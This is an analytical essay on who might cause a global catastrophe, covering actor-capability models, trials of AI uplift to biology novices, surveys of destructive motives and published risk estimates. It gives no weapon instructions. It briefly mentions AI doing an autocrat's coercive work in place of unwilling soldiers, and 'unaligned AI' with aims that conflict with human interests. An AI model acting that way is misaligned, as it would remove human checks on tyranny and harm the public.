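Technology can lower k as well as raise E. Suppose two scientists who did not choose each other for their views could make a weapon only by working together. If each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being willing, the chance that both are is 1 in 100 million. If a new tool lets either of them make it alone, the chance that at least one is willing is about 1 in 5,000, or 20,000 times higher. The chance rises without any change in their motives because neither can now stop the other by refusing to help.

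The same effect applies to governments. Amodei observes that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane those people are willing to be. He fears that AI systems could do this work instead, so autocrats would no longer need the consent of soldiers and police. A permanent worldwide tyranny created this way would be a stagnation risk in Torres's sense, and it would need far fewer willing people than past tyrannies did.

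### Weak actors, large programmes and powerful institutions

Far more individuals than governments probably want to cause a catastrophe, because there are more individuals, but governments are far more able to cause one. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models which of these differences matters more for biological attacks.

*Who Should We Fear More* models an attack as a chain of steps, from the first idea to the release, all of which must succeed. An actor's chance of passing a step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve. Power follows a power-law distribution, so weak actors are extremely common and very strong ones are rare. The model predicts that if an attack happened, the perpetrator would probably be a powerful actor, even though weak actors are much more common. As the number of necessary steps falls, however, weak actors can quickly become the more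 likely source.

As a simplified example, suppose one powerful actor has a 90 per cent chance of passing each step, 1,000 weak actors each have a 30 per cent chance, and each actor tries once.

| Steps needed | Successes expected from the powerful actor | Successes expected from the 1,000 weak actors | Weak actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.006 | 2% |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 31% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 2.4 | 80% |
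| 3 | 0.73 | 27 | 97% |

Weak actors almost always fail when there are ten steps, because they can fail at any one of them. When only three steps are left, there are enough weak actors to account for most of the expected successes. The total number of expected successes also rises from about a third to nearly 28, so a technology that removes steps increases the danger as well as changing its source.

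Motives can also change the answer, because the example assumes that every actor tries to cause a catastrophe. If the powerful actor were 100 times less likely to try than each weak one, the weak actors' share with ten steps would rise from 2 per cent to 63 per cent. The powerful actor could be a government with a great deal to lose, and the weak ones a thousand fanatics.

Michael Montague, a researcher at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, replied to Sandberg and Nelson in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*. He says they argued that disgruntled students and amateur biologists together make up most of the danger. Their model implies this only for attacks that need few steps, and it implies the opposite for attacks that need many. His conclusion that the serious threat comes from well-resourced actors is therefore closer to theirs than he suggests.

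Montague bases this conclusion on one step that he thinks is much harder than the others. A newly designed agent could cause a global catastrophe only if it spread widely, and he argues that nobody can calculate from its design whether it would. How an organism spreads depends mostly on its surroundings, which no laboratory can reproduce. The developers would therefore need repeated, expensive tests, and faster computers or better AI would not help much because the missing information is about the outside world. In his view, this rules out lone attackers and small groups. It also rules out accidental creation, because nobody goes through many rounds of redesign by accident.

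In the simplified example, one such step would reverse the result for short chains. Suppose an attack needs three ordinary steps and a fourth of this kind. The powerful actor has a 10 per cent chance of passing the fourth step, and each weak actor has a 1 in a million chance. Adding that step reduces the weak actors' share from 97 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent.

Montague argues that most governments avoid biological weapons because there are easier ways to make war. That leaves organizations large enough to afford the tests, small enough to escape notice and malevolent enough to want the result, and he gives Aum as an example. He recommends that intelligence agencies look for traces of testing programmes. He opposes strict controls on ordinary laboratory tools because he thinks these would mostly hinder the scientists who develop defences.

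The weak point of Montague's argument is his estimate that the difficult step is "tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times" harder than the earlier ones. He gives no measurements to support either figure. The Soviet Union, which ran a huge secret programme for decades, is also a large exception to his claim that governments avoid such weapons. And his model covers only newly designed pathogens. He regards a known disease as less dangerous because doctors already understand it, and he classifies the escape of a natural virus from a laboratory as a safety problem outside his subject. Even if he is right about lone attackers, there is still reason to worry about accidents with existing pathogens.

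The existential-risk researcher Luke Kemp goes further in attributing the risk to powerful institutions, which he calls "Agents of Doom". He includes nuclear weapons, climate change and AI as well as biology. No individual can build a nuclear arsenal or noticeably warm the planet through their own emissions. Kemp argues that the danger comes mainly from the armed forces of several countries, the fossil fuel industry and large technology companies, which gain profits or military advantage while everyone shares the risk.

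These institutions could cause a catastrophe without wanting one, by accepting a risk of it for the sake of profit or security. Willingness to accept that risk may well be positively correlated with the ability to cause a catastrophe. A company that worries less about safety can sometimes build a dangerous technology sooner, and a government that feels threatened has more reason to acquire nuclear weapons. The negative correlation that Amodei describes among individual biologists would then offer no reassurance about institutions.

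Torres's earlier work concentrated on people who might want to destroy the world, but in 2023 Torres argued for combining that approach with Kemp's. Kemp asks who would be most responsible if a catastrophe had already happened, while Sandberg and Nelson estimate who would be most likely to carry out a biological attack. The answers could differ, because a government that funded a dangerous invention might bear much of the responsibility if a lone fanatic later used it to cause a catastrophe.

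Despite these differences, Sandberg and Nelson, Montague, and Kemp all attribute most of the present risk to actors with large resources. Their agreement is not strong evidence, because it rests on models and arguments rather than a record of catastrophes. They would disagree more about a future in which technology had removed most of the difficult steps. Montague expects the hardest step to remain, whereas in Sandberg and Nelson's model the risk would then shift towards weak actors.

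### Testing whether AI makes novices capable

Researchers can partly measure whether a new technology increases the number of people able to cause a catastrophe. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes.

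Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the first core task, growing human cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. The AI group also generally got further through the other procedures before failing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show someone how to handle equipment.

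So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues designed it assuming that AI would raise completion from about 19 to 40 per cent. At the low completion rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining results from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

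This range is compatible with a doubling but hardly with a tripling. Amodei writes that Anthropic's own measurements from mid-2025 suggested that AI models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Those measurements may not have been of practical work, and results on a computer can be very different from results in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that AI made novices about four times as accurate on biology tasks that needed no laboratory. According to METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, one of the models available in the laboratory trial, OpenAI's o3, had already outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Even so, the available models did not enable many novices to finish the core sequence.

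A 1.4-fold increase in the number of capable people would be tiny compared with the hundredfold increase in the earlier example. But if an attack had ten independent steps and AI made success at each one 1.4 times as likely, the whole attack would be about 29 times as likely to succeed. The trial showed no sign of such compounding. Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.3-fold improvement for the three core tasks together, about the same as for a single task.

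Completing the tasks would not make anyone capable of causing a catastrophe. The organizers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, and participants did not have to obtain materials, set anything up or combine the steps into a complete project. But real attackers, unlike the participants, could study at home and take longer than eight weeks. The participants also differed greatly from Amodei's disturbed loner. Four-fifths were undergraduates, half were in biological fields, and they received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study. Even so, 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions. The trial measured how much AI adds to the ability of people who are willing to turn up, and many violent people may lack the patience to do so.

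The models have also improved since then. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), biologists at the research organizations SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI models and their laboratory notebooks. They focus on the task of assembling pieces of DNA, which 12 of the 77 people in the AI group completed. The original analysis had suggested that 56 of the 77 chose the right materials, so most failures seemed to come from a lack of manual skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. Rodriguez and colleagues trace part of the problem to consequential mistakes by the 2025 models that, they report, 2026 models no longer make.

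On their figures, 12 of the 29 people who had a workable plan succeeded, or 41 per cent. If everyone who requested materials had been given a workable plan and had succeeded at the same rate, there would have been about 25 successes. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who worked out the right plan were likely to be more capable than the rest. Still, it suggests that better advice could roughly double the number of successes at this task without any improvement in the novices' practical skills.

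Nobody has yet published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The result of such a trial would matter most for lone attackers, who, according to Chan and colleagues, gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting but still have to do the physical work themselves. Organized groups can act on the same information more easily because they can pool skills and equipment. States gain relatively less because they are already so capable, but even a small improvement could have larger consequences when combined with their specialist staff and automated laboratories. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement among novices.

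## What is known about who would want to destroy the world

The evidence about who would want to destroy the world comes mostly from the histories of violent people and groups, and from surveys that researchers designed for other purposes. Researchers can't test this motive in a laboratory the way they can measure a novice's skill, because nobody can run a trial to see who would end the world if given the chance.

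### The doomsday button

One way to sort these people is to ask, as Torres does, who would press a doomsday button on purpose. The question leaves out skill, money and effort, so the answer depends only on what a person wants.

Torres argues that only someone both suicidal and omnicidal would deliberately press a button that causes extinction. This rules out most of the people security services worry about. Nationalist and Marxist terrorists want to change the world, so they need people to survive. Suicide bombers and kamikaze pilots die to help a group they expect to outlive them. Governments generally want to survive. A button that permanently wrecked civilization would tempt more people, since they could hope to live through it and might not want anyone to die.

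The two conditions are slightly too strict. An attacker who wanted all outsiders dead, and wrongly believed that his own group was protected, could cause extinction without being suicidal. One of Torres's examples is a button that would sterilize everyone, which would end the species without killing the person who pressed it. These exceptions add some people to the list, but most terrorists and states are still not on it.

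### Five kinds of people and institutions

Apocalyptic believers expect a final war or judgement, and a few of them try to bring it about. According to Torres, Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in Tokyo to help start a third world war. But the cult taught that people with "great karma", and those under its protection, would survive. By contrast, 39 members of Heaven's Gate, an American group, killed themselves in March 1997 but did not try to kill anyone else. They believed that a spacecraft following a comet would collect them.

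Torres found no notable group that wanted both its own death and everyone else's. This may be because movements usually attract members by promising them a better place in a future world, which a movement that planned to kill everyone could promise only in an afterlife. Torres thinks the ingredients of such a creed already exist, so the lack of a past example is only mildly reassuring.

A few radical environmentalists think the Earth would be better off without people. In 2010 James Lee entered the Discovery Channel's building near Washington with a gun and explosives, and police shot him dead after several hours of negotiation. He wanted the channel to broadcast programmes about reversing civilization, and he wanted people to stop having children, whom he called "FUTURE catastrophic pollution". Torres thinks Lee would probably have pressed the sterilizing button. Such people are very unusual.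 Most environmental movements are peaceful, and even the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement rejects violence and coercion.

Negative utilitarians think that reducing suffering is all that matters, or matters far more than anything else. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that this view seems to require a benevolent "world-exploder". He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Using it would prevent all future suffering, so on this view the ruler would have a duty to use it. No real weapon can do this. An engineered plague would cause enormous suffering, and if it failed to kill everyone it might leave the survivors worse off for centuries, so even somebody who accepted the argument would have a reason not to release one.

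Idiosyncratic killers act on a private grievance. Torres thinks this category probably has the most potential members. In 1999 Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold killed 13 people at Columbine High School in Colorado, and then themselves. They had also planted propane bombs that could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria but failed to explode. Torres asks what would have happened if their hatred had spread from their schoolmates to the whole world. Harris's seems to have done so, since he wrote in his journal about wanting to kill mankind. He may be the clearest real example of someone both suicidal and omnicidal, although a teenager's journal is weak evidence of what he would have done if he'd had the means to kill everyone.

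Not everyone with a private grievance wants to kill. Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder in a long zoning dispute with his town, spent two hours in 2004 demolishing buildings there with an armoured bulldozer and then shot himself. Nobody else died, and some residents said he had tried to avoid hurting people. Someone like him with a grudge against civilization could pose a stagnation risk without wanting to kill anyone.

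States, too, mainly pose a risk of stagnation, at least when they act on purpose. Torres imagines North Korea becoming a world government that keeps absolute control until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. A benevolent world government could end the same way if a tyrant took it over.

Torres's 2016 list also included superintelligent machines but not negative utilitarians, whom Torres added in the two 2018 papers. Those papers also defined an apocalyptic agent as anyone who would press the button. In 2023 Torres separated agents' goals from their motives and listed four goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, starting a global or apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. The separation is useful because people with similar motives can have very different goals. Lee and Ted Kaczynski both wanted to protect nature, but Lee wanted humanity to stop reproducing, while Kaczynski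 wanted to end industrial society. Counting angry environmentalists would therefore be a poor way to estimate how many people want extinction.

The cases show that such motives exist, but they are very little evidence of how common the motives are, because Torres chose the cases for being extreme. Torres's "Yes, probably" is also a guess about what a man who is now dead would have done with a hypothetical machine.

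### Attempts to put a number on the tail

The best-known figure comes from Bostrom, who thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million (more than 8,000 people worldwide) belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment could deter. He supports this with the general argument that human character and circumstances vary so much that some fraction of people will do almost anything, however immoral or self-defeating.

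This argument makes it likely that the fraction is above zero, but doesn't show how large it is. It could be one in a billion, which would mean eight people. Bostrom cites no data for his figure of one in a million, and he had in mind people who would destroy a city. The number who would kill everyone must be smaller, perhaps by a factor of thousands.

Surveys seem to give much higher numbers. *Some people just want to watch the world burn* (Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues, 2021) studied the "need for chaos", a desire to destroy the established order and start again. It surveyed representative samples of about 5,000 people each in the United States and Britain, and about 1,000 each in Canada and Australia. Respondents rated seven statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and a statistical method put people with similar answers into four groups. The table paraphrases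 four of the statements and gives each group's average rating for them, along with the range of the group's size across the four countries.

| Statement | Low Chaos | Rebuilders | Medium Chaos | High Chaos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I fantasize about a natural disaster killing most of humanity so that a small group can start again | 1.3 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| Society should be burned to the ground | 1.2 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
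| I get a kick out of natural disasters in foreign countries | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| I sometimes feel like destroying beautiful things | 1.1 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| Share of respondents | 60–70% | 8–13% | 15–21% | 3–10% |

In the United States, 5 per cent of respondents were in the High Chaos group, which would be about 13 million adults. That is 50,000 times Bostrom's rate, but the survey asked about something different. Even the first statement, the closest to omnicide, describes a fantasy in which a natural disaster kills most people and a small group survives. Someone who agrees with it might well expect to survive. Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, found that people who want to destroy the political order hope to gain status, which they could not do by dying with everyone else.

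Some of the 5 per cent may also have been answering carelessly. All seven statements point in the same direction, so a person who clicked "agree" for every one would be placed in the High Chaos group. That group's average ratings were all close to 6, whether the subject was political institutions or foreign earthquakes. Later researchers added two statements in favour of order to correct for people who agree with everything. The High Chaos group was also larger in Canada and Australia (10 and 8 per cent), where one company ran the surveys, than in the United States and Britain (5 and 3 per cent), where another company did. The countries may really differ, or one company's respondents may answer less carefully than the other's.

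*Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* (Bertrams and Krispenz, 2026) found, in a sample of 817 German speakers, that people who scored higher on the scale were more willing to use illegal and violent means for political ends. It also found that enjoying destruction and wanting to rebuild were separate but correlated attitudes. However, *Mindset to gain?* (Fitz, Stecula and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody knows whether people high in need for chaos do what they say they would, and that surveys often overstate support for political violence when they ask about it in the abstract.

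An experiment by Fitz and colleagues suggests that people high in need for chaos do not simply want destruction. American respondents imagined that six million jobs depended on a government debt deal and chose between two options. One would save two million jobs for certain, while the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all six million and otherwise saved none. Half the respondents read the same options described in terms of jobs lost. Most people avoid a gamble when thinking about gains and accept one when thinking about losses, but people high in need for chaos did the opposite. If they had simply wanted destruction, they should have preferred the gamble under both descriptions, but they became cautious when the options were described as losses. The choice was hypothetical, so this is only modest evidence.

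Researchers have also surveyed people's views on extinction without asking who wants it. Stefan Schubert and his colleagues asked people to compare no catastrophe, one that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter thought the step from 80 to 100 per cent was worse than the step from zero to 80, according to the British Psychological Society. This may mean that someone already willing to kill most of humanity would not see killing the remainder as a fundamentally different act, though it doesn't mean that the other respondents would welcome extinction.

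Apocalyptic belief is far more common than apocalyptic violence. In a survey of 1,409 Americans reported in UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now*, about a third agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, the researchers also asked respondents whether the end would be good or bad, and how much influence they felt they had over it. A dangerous believer would presumably have to expect the end soon, welcome it and feel able to hasten it, so the share of respondents who held all three views would be more informative than the one-third figure.

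Personality disorders are an even weaker guide to who would want to destroy the world. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on an online forum, estimates that psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder each affect about 2 per cent of the population, or more. Most of these people never kill anyone, and narcissists in particular have no obvious reason to want everyone dead, because they want other people's admiration.

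Polls about hypothetical buttons have not established how many people would want to destroy the world. YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026) asked roughly half of its 1,112 American respondents to imagine a worldwide vote. If more than half of humanity pressed blue, everyone would live. Otherwise only those who pressed red would live. Blue got 64 per cent and red 19 per cent. But red guarantees the presser's own survival, so the question measures trust and self-preservation, and a suicidal person would have no reason to choose it. A poll in a forum post called *Thought experiment given a button to terminate all humanity* did ask about ending all life. Two of the five respondents said yes, but that sample is too small to show how common the wish is.

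### Why a survey cannot find one person in a million

A bigger and better survey would help less than one might expect, because it could not rule out low rates. Suppose researchers asked 10,000 people whether they would press the doomsday button, and nobody said yes. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3 in 10,000. The result is therefore compatible with any lower rate. In general, if none of n people says yes, the highest plausible rate is about 3/n.

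| People asked, none of whom says yes | Highest plausible rate | Equivalent number of people worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 24 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 2.4 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 8 |

Some people would say yes in a survey because they were joking, bored or confused. Arceneaux and colleagues noticed that the Medium Chaos respondents in Britain and the United States tended to admit that they don't take surveys seriously. In one study by Fitz and colleagues, 650 of 3,463 people failed a simple attention check.

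Suppose one person in a million would really press a button to destroy the world, and one in a hundred would say they would without meaning it. A survey of a million people would then produce about 10,000 false positives and one true positive. An attention check that removed 99 per cent of the false positives would still leave about 100 for the one true positive.

Researchers could not fix the survey by subtracting the people who say yes as a joke, either. Even if they knew that exactly 1 per cent of people answer yes falsely, the number of false answers would vary by chance from one survey to the next. They would have to ask about 40 billion people to detect one extra yes per million above this variation.

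Real omnicidal agents might also say no, because anyone with a serious plan would have good reason to hide it. Interviews would deal with jokes better than a questionnaire does, but they would not solve this problem. The answers would also not give a value of P, because pressing an imaginary button takes a second, whereas a real attack might take years of work, during which the person could lose interest or be caught. P also includes accidents, which a question about wishes cannot measure.

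### What sixty years without nuclear war can tell us

The behaviour of leaders who already have the weapons is more direct evidence. If the American leader and the Soviet or Russian leader have been the only capable actors, about 60 years without a civilization-ending war amounts to about 120 actor-years in which neither started one. By the same rule as for surveys, the highest plausible P is about 3/120, or 2.5 per cent a year for each leader.

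This is a very weak limit. It is about 70 times the P that would give civilization a median lifetime of 1,000 years.

| P per leader per year | Chance of 60 years without a trigger | Median lifetime from now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.035% | 96% | 1,000 years |
| 0.5% | 55% | 69 years |
| 1% | 30% | 34 years |
| 2.5% | 5% | 14 years |

The record makes the bottom row hard to believe, but it is only weak evidence for choosing among the others. A world with a median lifetime of 1,000 years is only about three times as likely to produce this record as one with a median of 34 years. Someone who initially thought the shorter lifetime ten times more likely should still think it about three times more likely after seeing the record. Two leaders would have to go more than 4,000 years without a trigger to bring the limit down to 0.035 per cent.

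The calculation also treats 120 actor-years as 120 separate tests, although fewer than 20 people have held the two posts since the mid-1960s. If the risk depends on each leader's fixed character, there have been only about 18 tests. Even if 15 per cent of leaders were certain to start such a war while in office, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that none of the 18 was one of them. The good behaviour of past leaders is therefore limited evidence that the next one will not start such a war.

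Only survivors can carry out this test, as with the record for biotechnology, so it is even weaker evidence about wars that would have killed everyone. Near misses avoid part of this problem because survivors can see them. Bostrom writes that archives opened after the Cold War revealed a "disconcerting array" of incidents that seem to have brought the world to the brink. To estimate P from these incidents, historians would have to judge how likely each one was to escalate, and they disagree. Some scholars think humanity needed a great deal of luck to survive. The incidents also involve faulty equipment and misunderstandings, not only intentions, so even a reliable P for nuclear leaders would not show how many of them had destructive motives.

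### Will such motives become more common?

Torres predicted in 2016 that environmental decline would breed both apocalyptic movements and ecological terrorism, since some activists might turn to violence as the damage became more obvious. The argument about apocalyptic groups comes from the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, who thinks people are more likely to see a crisis in cosmic terms when it threatens their identity, when they can't bear the thought of losing, and when no ordinary solution seems possible. Floods, droughts and famines also resemble the signs of the end in many religions, so they could strengthen existing apocalyptic beliefs.

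The first ten years do not show a steady rise in terrorism as a whole. Worldwide deaths from terrorism fell after the mid-2010s, when the Islamic State lost most of its territory, even though the planet kept warming. Torres wrote near the peak, so a fall was likely anyway. Jihadist violence has grown in drought-affected parts of the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, which could support the prediction. But the region has also had coups and civil wars, so it is hard to say how much the climate contributed.

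Total deaths from terrorism are a poor test of Torres's prediction because most terrorists are fighting over territory and government. Attacks like James Lee's, by people who want humanity to disappear, are so rare that even a doubling would be hard to notice. If there were normally one per decade on average, about a quarter of decades would have two or more by chance. If the average doubled to two, about 40 per cent of decades would still have one or none. Torres gave no figure for the expected increase, which makes the prediction even harder to check.

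Torres also expected apocalyptic belief to spread. In a 2010 poll by the Pew Research Center, 41 per cent of Americans said that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. In a 2012 Pew poll, 83 per cent of people in Afghanistan and 68 per cent in Turkey expected the Mahdi, a messianic figure in Islam, to come in their lifetime. Almost none of these believers have ever attacked anyone because of their belief, so whatever turns a rare believer violent probably matters much more than a rise of several percentage points in the share of people who believe.

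Torres expects apocalyptic feeling to rise around 2076, the Islamic year 1500, because the Iranian Revolution and the seizure of the Grand Mosque in Mecca both happened around the start of the year 1400. In the United States, Torres suggests watching 19 April, the date of the deadly end of the Waco siege in 1993 and of the Oklahoma City bombing two years later. Anniversaries may help the police guess when somebody who already wants to attack will do so, but they are much weaker evidence that more people will want to attack, and a single turn of the Islamic century is too little to establish a pattern.

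*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a different route, in which simulated atrocities become popular entertainment and people begin to talk about destroying humanity, partly as a joke. Some then come to want it seriously. They might want to punish humanity for past evils, end human suffering, feel ultimate power over others, or clear the way for AI to replace people. The last motive has no counterpart among the human types in Torres's 2016 list. The paper presents this as a scenario, not an evidence-based forecast. If it happened, surveys would become even less useful, because jokes about omnicide would become more common along with the real desire for it.

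Population ageing could also reduce destructive motives. Arceneaux and colleagues found in all four countries that men and young people were more likely to be Rebuilders or in the High Chaos group. If the age difference is due to youth rather than birth year, an older population should contain a smaller share of both groups. But the psychologists who study need for chaos think it is a response by people who crave status to feeling shut out by society, rather than a fixed trait, so a long economic slump could increase it in a few years.

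A person's score can change over time. Bertrams and Krispenz report a correlation of about 0.7 between people's first and second scores on the English questionnaire, which they answered five and a half weeks to ten months apart. Some of the difference must be noise, but some may be real change. A laboratory that checked its staff only when it hired them could therefore miss someone who became dangerous later.

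## How published risk estimates treat motives and technology

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many people would want to destroy the world, or how often they would try. Yet researchers have published many probabilities of human-made catastrophe, and each depends on an assumption about how people will behave, which most researchers leave unstated.

### Three estimates of biological extinction

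In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated the chance of human extinction from biological weapons in three ways. Their highest estimate is more than ten thousand times their lowest.

The highest estimate comes from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford. The median participant gave a 2 per cent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, and a 0.05 per cent chance that a natural one would. Participants estimated only how likely each kind of disaster was. A participant could have reached 2 per cent by imagining a few reckless governments, or thousands of capable biologists with a handful of fanatics among them.

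The lowest estimate is for research that makes viruses more dangerous. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent chance per year that an accident in American research of this kind would cause a pandemic. Gryphon judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled the figure. They then multiplied it by four, assuming that the United States does a quarter of the world's relevant research. This gave a yearly chance of a pandemic of 0.016 to 0.8 per cent. They assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe, a number they call "somewhat arbitrary". The resulting risk of existential catastrophe is between 1.6 in 100 million and 8 in 10 million per year.

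Motives enter this calculation mainly through the doubling, which adds as much risk from deliberate misuse as from accidents. If misuse were ten times as likely, the total would be only 5.5 times as high, because the risk from accidents would stay the same. If misuse were a tenth as likely, the total would fall by 45 per cent. But the 1 in 10,000 figure, which nobody has measured, is also supposed to cover cases in which scientists cause harm on purpose, so it includes some of the assumption about motives.

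The remaining method extrapolates from past violence. In the record of chemical and biological terrorism, attacks become about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in casualties. If this pattern held at every scale, about 14 in a million attacks would kill more than 5 billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that one attack occurs per year and that a tenth of attacks that large would lead to extinction, which gives an extinction risk of 1.4 in a million per year. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives 0.5 in a million.

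This extrapolation puts somebody who posts anthrax to a newsroom and somebody who wants everyone dead on the same line. The line should fall more steeply at the far end if people willing to kill billions are much rarer than people willing to kill five, and less steeply if new technology makes it much easier to kill billions. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that their historical models leave out the main source of future risk, which is technology that could put advanced bioweapons within many more people's reach. They also warn that a war between great powers could give governments more reason to use such weapons, but they do not quantify this.

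### Estimates sorted by type of danger

The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). These are some of his figures for the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
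| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Everything, including risks not listed here | 1 in 6 |

Ord presents these estimates as his own judgements and says that each could easily be three times too high or too low. They account for people's probable response to the dangers, so they are not forecasts of what would happen if everybody carried on as before.

Each figure in Ord's table combines the number of actors who will have the technology (E) with each one's yearly chance of setting off a catastrophe (P). His estimate for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 over a century, means that E × P averages about 0.00034 per year. Ten governments with a P of 1 in 30,000 would produce that risk, and so would 100,000 biologists with a P of 1 in 300 million. The table doesn't show which case Ord has in mind, although the two need different responses. Better diplomacy and safer state laboratories would reduce the risk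 from governments, but reducing the risk from biologists would require some way to find one dangerous person among a great many harmless ones.

"Unaligned AI" is the only entry in the table named after a disposition, since it means AI whose aims conflict with human interests.

Human-made risks are more than a thousand times greater than natural ones in Ord's table, but this gap does not by itself show that motives are important, because it doesn't separate motives from technology. The same is true of a claim the Future of Life Institute quotes from a companion paper, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *Human Agency and Global Catastrophic Biorisks* (2017), which attributes "the vast majority" of catastrophic biological risk to human agency. The paper contrasts "human agency" with nature, so the term covers inventions as well as the people who use them.

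Elsewhere in the book, Ord considers a change in how agents behave. He guesses that existential risk over the coming century would fall by about a tenth if the great powers were certain not to go to war with each other. By his figures, great-power war therefore accounts for more than one percentage point of risk, well above his direct estimate for nuclear war. This estimate is only partly about motives, because wars also speed up the development of weapons.

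In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected estimates from a larger group of 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of these, 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 9 per cent and of extinction at 1 per cent, while the median expert put them at 20 per cent and 6 per cent.

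Superforecasters and biorisk experts agreed most closely about natural diseases. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the median estimate for a catastrophe from a natural pathogen was 1 per cent among superforecasters and 0.85 per cent among experts. For the other biological risks, the superforecasters generally gave lower figures than the experts. This pattern could mean that the groups disagreed about human nature, since natural diseases have no motives. It could equally arise because natural diseases have a long historical record or because they do not depend on future inventions. A later survey asked about bioweapons used by states separately from those used by other groups. Its results show which actors worried the forecasters, but not whether they expected many capable actors or very dangerous ones.

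### Forecasts that depend on what AI can do

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 study of how large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, might change biological risk. A panel of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without special assumptions and then under various scenarios.

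| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Both kinds of safeguard would reduce access. AI companies would keep their models proprietary and make them harder to trick into giving dangerous help, and the law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. All 13 capability scenarios in the study were about what AI could do, so the experts never had to say what would happen if more people wanted to cause an epidemic.

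Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, which made the hypothetical figure of 1.5 per cent look more like a forecast.

The newest figure is much lower. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before and after they learned that AI had given novices little help in a laboratory trial. The median estimate for 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2025 panel's 1.5 per cent, because the panel was different and the outcome was slightly broader, since an outbreak could also count by causing $1 trillion of damage. But 0.2 per cent is the better current estimate, because those forecasters knew how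 novices had performed in a real laboratory.

Forecasters in the first survey disagreed widely around the median. A quarter gave 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter gave 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold difference. They were also estimating accidents and attacks together, so one forecaster worried about laboratory leaks and another worried about terrorists could have given the same answer for unrelated reasons.

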